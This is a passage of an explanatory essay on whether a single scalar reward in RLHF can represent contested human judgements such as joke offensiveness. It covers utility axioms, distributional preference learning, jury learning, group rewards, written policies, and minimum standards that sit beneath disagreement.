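There is good evidence that people disagree about some material, such as satire of a religion, but the evidence is weak for bread recipes and racial abuse. The score does keep some information about disagreement, because a close vote leaves two replies with similar scores, so the claim that it discards disagreement is slightly too strong. But two replies also get similar scores when everyone finds them much alike, so similar scores don't show that people disagreed.

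The hardest question is whether the disagreement should matter. Suppose a user asks for a joke about her brother's weight. If everyone finds such jokes slightly stale, the model should just write a fresher one. If most people enjoy them and a few are deeply hurt, it should perhaps ask how the brother feels about his weight. But some disagreement should make no difference. A careless click shouldn't count, and arguably neither should the vote of someone who likes a joke because he despises the people it mocks. Somebody therefore has to decide which disagreements should matter.

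### When one number can represent a preference

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, specifies when one number can represent a person's preferences. It concerns choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a teasing toast and a 30% chance of a stale one. This suits language models, because a policy writes different replies with different probabilities and training maximises its average score. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the theorem's four axioms:

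- Completeness: given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

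A person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when some function u gives higher numbers to the options she prefers, gives equal numbers to options she is indifferent between, and values a gamble at the average of its outcomes:

u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B)

Continuity lets us put numbers on these preferences. We give the teasing toast 1 and no toast 0. If the user thinks a stale toast is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the teasing toast and a 40% chance of no toast, the stale toast gets 0.6. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

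Lambert says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, although essentially none of its conditions hold. People's preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions. Only some of these properties violate the theorem's axioms. Circular preferences violate transitivity, but someone who cares about both wit and kindness can still always know which toast she prefers.

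The theorem also applies to only one person's preferences. A group whose members each satisfy the axioms can still, by majority vote, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training a reward model doesn't test whether the axioms hold, because the Bradley–Terry formula yields scores for almost any set of comparisons.

### Jokes that resist ranking

Completeness is the axiom that contested judgements are most likely to violate. It requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, so having neither attitude violates it. The small improvement argument is the usual way to tell this apart from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would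 beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to.

Jokes can produce the same pattern. An annotator may find a joke about the brother's weight neither more nor less offensive than one about his faith. If someone softens a word in the weight joke, it becomes milder, but she may still be unable to call it milder than the joke about faith. If so, the two original jokes weren't equally offensive.

Some philosophers reply that the careers do have a definite order that we don't know. Others think "better" is vague, so that one career is better or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal that scores can't express. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that all comparative expressions in natural language allow any two things of the relevant kind to be compared. If so, any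 two jokes can be compared for offensiveness, although two communities could still rank them differently.

Raleigh objects instead, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, that someone who assumes completeness can use the same judgements to conclude that transitivity fails. The annotator's three judgements conflict with the two axioms together, but don't show which one to give up. This is a good objection to using the argument against completeness, but it doesn't help the scalar reward, which needs both axioms.

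*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also cites two experimental studies as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Annotation data can't easily show these gaps because annotators generally have to choose between two replies and can't mark them as incomparable, a limitation that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes.

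One alternative is to score each joke with an interval instead of a single number. If the weight joke's offensiveness runs from 3 to 5 and the faith joke's from 2 to 6, neither ranks higher, and softening the weight joke to between 2.8 and 4.8 still leaves them unranked. A joke scored between 7 and 8 is still clearly more offensive than both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends exploring representations like this because they make hard choices visible.

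### The case for one score

A language model has to choose a reply even when the options are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, grants that picking arbitrarily is fine when little depends on the choice, as with holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. But he objects that a system built to maximise a score can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie, so it can't identify when to stop and deliberate. Keeping a separate score for each objective doesn't solve this, because the standard method then discards only options that another option matches or beats on every objective. It would keep a toast that is slightly funnier than its rival and vastly crueller, although nobody would find that choice hard.

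A defender of the scalar reward can argue that it also applies to clarifying questions, such as "Does your brother mind jokes about his weight?" If annotators prefer that question when a joke would divide people, the reward model can learn to score it highly.

The defender's best argument is that a score needn't be pooled. The developer can give the reward model a third input, c, for the community or setting, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, c). The same joke can then score well for one family and badly for another, and the Bradley–Terry formula still works. The second premise is true only of scores that ignore c. To use c, the developer has to record who judged each reply and choose whose c applies when a conversation involves several communities.

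A single score is also convenient. The usual reinforcement-learning algorithms need one, and researchers could rank every token in a reward model's vocabulary only because each token had one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which is otherwise critical of reward functions, accepts that they are useful largely because they are compact, since a long list of comparisons gives little guidance about a new case. But researchers can test a score without knowing what rule produced it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the formulas used in training as implicit rules for combining preferences, and list auditing the results as an unsolved problem in the field.

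A model can be trained without a scalar reward. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which directly uses predicted choices between pairs of replies to find a policy whose replies annotators would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. This still works when majority preferences form a cycle. However, it imposes a different voting rule. In the earlier example where 60% of annotators prefer the blunt joke to each alternative, it would settle on the blunt joke, whereas the Bradley–Terry score favoured the compromise.

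The last argument for keeping a single pooled score is that some limits shouldn't depend on what most annotators think. A developer may want to rule out jokes that threaten a particular person, no matter how many annotators find them funny. Preserving every disagreement would be a mistake in such cases.

### Predicting a spread of reactions

The remedy proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean, m, and a spread, s, and predicts choices like this:

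P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the sigmoid function does. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If A's spread rises to 2, it should win only 69% of the time. Training can therefore identify a divisive reply from its inconsistent results against both good and bad replies, without a record of who judged it. A second, "categorical" version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

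The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the first version, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture, with the rest attributed to hidden context. The method detected that the mixture combined two questions, although it had not been given this information. The lower figure for harmlessness than for helpfulness is also consistent with people disagreeing more about harm than about help, though careless answers could have the same effect.

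A developer can use the spread to be cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range instead of at the middle. The researchers used the 1st percentile, which for the first version is the mean minus 2.326 times the spread. A reply with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 then scores −2.65, below a reply with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, which scores −0.16. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it matched people's choices about helpfulness.

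| Trained on the mixed data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a range did worse than the standard model until the researchers added caution, which reduced helpfulness only slightly. A reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred far fewer harmful answers, but its judgements of helpfulness were no better than chance.

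The method restores the distinction between a joke that mildly bothers everyone and one that badly offends a few. The developer must still choose how far down the range of scores to look. At the 1st percentile, the most offended people have something close to a veto, as the most corruptible readers did under the Hicklin test. The version with a mean and a spread can also give a joke a lower score because a few people adore it, since their views widen the range in both directions.

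### Choosing a jury

A predicted range shows how much people disagree, but not which people disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. A moderator specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of the 100 averages.

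On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model that made the same prediction for every annotator was wrong by 0.90 on average. Giving the new model the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and giving it the individual annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed sixteen of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the pool behind the original data. The juries reversed the standard model's verdict on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing 46% of the time, compared with 37% on the others. Some of the reversals may be due to the more accurate model rather than the new jurors, because the comparison changed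 both at once.

The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which gives someone whose post was removed a specific point to dispute. A moderator can vary the jury by subject, for example by including more women when a comment is about sexual harassment.

A jury can still give a policy one number as its reward, but the developer must specify whose reactions the number represents, and can choose badly. Gordon and colleagues warn that racist jurors will produce a racist model, that platforms could use juries to evade blame, and that the records might expose private facts about annotators. The jurors also never deliberate, and none of them has read the comment. The program may base a confident prediction about a rare combination of identities on only a handful of people, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested jury places because the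 data contained too few matching annotators.

### Scores for groups and for individuals

A developer who worries about minorities could train a separate reward model for each group and use a reply's lowest score as its reward. Suppose a joke about weight scores 3 with a large group and −1 with a small one, while a joke about music scores 1 with both. If the large group makes up 80% of users, the weight joke has the higher average score, 2.2 to 1, but the music joke gets the higher reward because its lowest score is 1 rather than −1.

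This depends on where each scale starts. Comparisons within the small group would fit equally well if all its scores were 3 higher. The weight joke would then score 3 and 2, and the music joke 1 and 4, so the weight joke would win on the lowest score as well. The developer has to fix a common zero, perhaps by scoring a refusal as 0 in every group. The units raise a similar problem, because Bradley–Terry scores lie closer together when a group's members disagree, so a divided minority may get less protection than a united one. The more groups the developer recognises, the closer the rule comes to letting the most easily offended people decide.

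Reporting results by group is a more modest step. If 90 comparisons from one group have an average margin of 2 in favour of the preferred reply, and 10 from another have an average of −1, the overall average is 1.7. Weighting the groups equally gives 0.5, but both averages hide the second group's negative margin. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in two datasets, where a trained model tended to fit people from the less common education groups worst.

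Direct preference optimisation uses a fixed constant to set how sharply a difference in scores affects choices. One method replaces this constant with a range of values learned from the data. On a dataset of more than 1,500 annotators chosen for their varied values, it improved the group-weighted margin over the standard method and left the overall margin about the same. It needs no group labels, but it offers no guarantee for the worst-off group. It also gives less weight to preferences that seem weak or ambiguous, but two groups with strong, opposite views of a joke could look much like one group with no strong view.

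Instead of pooling ratings, a system can predict a separate score for each person. Jaggi and colleagues built one that predicts a person's toxicity ratings as accurately as jury learning does on the same dataset. Personal scores would stop the majority's taste from deciding what a user may read. The researchers warn against using demographics as a shortcut, because this treats a group's members as if they all thought alike.

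Personal scores are also a problem for offensiveness because the user is often not the person a joke would hurt. The sister who asks for a toast may find jokes about weight hilarious, and a homophobic user's personal score would reward anti-gay slurs. The developer has to decide which judgements to leave to the user's taste.

### Written policies and replies that report disagreement

A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can read a policy along with the conversation and decide whether a reply complies. This can restore context and reasons that a single score loses. The policy can treat a quoted slur differently from one aimed at somebody, and the model can cite the clause it applied. The developer can also revise a clause quickly, though the ShieldGemma test showed that this can have side effects. Each judgement takes more computation than producing a score,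 and the steps the model writes down may not be what produced its verdict.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes writing principles in ordinary language as an attempt to avoid numerical weights. It argues that no set of weights can be correct, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure. A model given the principles "be funny" and "don't be cruel" can resolve conflicts between them differently at a wedding and at a funeral, but it still has to resolve them each time. The developer also has to choose whose principles to include. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution itself combines people's preferences, in this case about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

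Another option is Overton pluralism, a proposal that Kazeev and Phan (2026) describe in *Position*, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views instead of choosing one. If a user asked whether the Danish cartoons were offensive, the reply could explain why many Muslims thought so and why many defenders of the cartoons did not. A single verdict would hide that disagreement from the user.

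Presenting a range of reasonable views is less useful in a birthday toast, where a survey of opinion about the jokes would be out of place, or for deciding whether to remove a post. The developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Some reward models already scored non-committal answers such as "depends" highly, so a developer who rewards balance may get evasion instead.

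### A quoted slur, judged three ways

Suppose a history teacher asks for a handout on a segregationist's speech. The model can quote a slur in full or blank out most of its letters.

With distributional preference learning, the full quotation might have a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.5, and the blanked version a mean of 1.6 and a spread of 0.4. The full quotation scores higher on average, but at the cautious end of the range it scores about −1.5, against 0.7 for the blanked version. The blanked version scores higher whenever the developer compares the two below roughly the 36th percentile. Which version appears in the handout therefore depends on the developer's choice of percentile, which nobody made with history lessons in mind.

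A jury makes the choice more visible. Suppose jurors from the group the slur targets would rate the full quotation 1.6 for toxicity on average, other jurors would rate it 0.6, and a verdict of 1 or more blocks it. A jury of twelve with two members of the targeted group gives 0.77 and lets the quotation through. With five members it gives 1.02 and blocks it. But changing the jury won't help if the annotators behind the predictions rated isolated comments, because the program is then predicting how people would react to the word without the lesson.

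A policy-reading model does see the teacher's request. If the policy allows slurs "quoted for teaching", the model passes the full quotation. If the policy adds "where the exact word is necessary", the model has to judge what the lesson needs, and two historians might disagree about that. It also can't check whether the user is a teacher. Of the three methods, this one deals best with missing context, the main source of disagreement about the handout, but it doesn't account for a pupil who understands the context and is still hurt.

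### A floor beneath the disagreement

Kazeev and Phan think that preserving people's disagreements can go too far. Same-sex relationships are a crime in 67 countries, and in many places most people surveyed reject them. A model that matched local opinion would have to accommodate that view, for instance by treating homosexuality as an illness. A developer who refuses to allow this overrules the majority. Kazeev and Phan conclude that there is no neutral position on such questions, and that developers should openly set non-negotiable minimum standards.

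Under their floor, a model should pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it should adapt to local conventions, such as how formally people speak, and to legitimate differences in values, such as how much weight to give family duty against independence. It shouldn't adapt to values that violate the floor, however popular they are.

A floor of this kind doesn't fit easily into a scalar reward. If no amount of wit can make up for a violation, replies have a lexicographic order, in which the floor is compared first and wit matters only between replies that are level on it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such orderings, which break the continuity axiom. Continuity would require some gamble between a brilliant toast and one that violates the floor to be exactly as good as a dull toast that doesn't violate it. But any chance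 of the violation makes the gamble worse than the dull toast, and without that chance the gamble is just the brilliant toast, which is better.

Developers can imitate a floor with a large penalty, but only roughly. If a violation loses 1,000 points, and a riskier style of joke adds 1 point per reply, the policy gains from that style as long as fewer than one reply in 1,000 violates the floor. Over a million replies, that could mean nearly 1,000 violations. Developers could instead block violations before scoring the replies, but that works only as well as their method of detecting them. So the argument that some limits shouldn't depend on a poll, though first made in defence of the single score, is partly a reason to supplement it.

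Somebody must still set the floor, and Kazeev and Phan accept that theirs comes from a particular tradition. But they argue that each part is judged against something other than public opinion. Accuracy, for example, is judged against reality, and honesty against what the model itself represents as true. They also want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it, an opportunity that most annotation does not offer.

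The reply works well for accuracy but much less well for offensiveness. "Women, back to the kitchen!" makes no factual claim and is legal in many countries. Kazeev and Phan treat a difference as legitimate when no external benchmark shows one side to be right, so people could apparently differ legitimately about this remark. Yet they count reproducing a population's misogyny as a violation of the floor. To exclude the remark, they would need another principle, perhaps that a model must not demean people for who they are, and someone would then have to decide whether the brother's weight is part of who he is.
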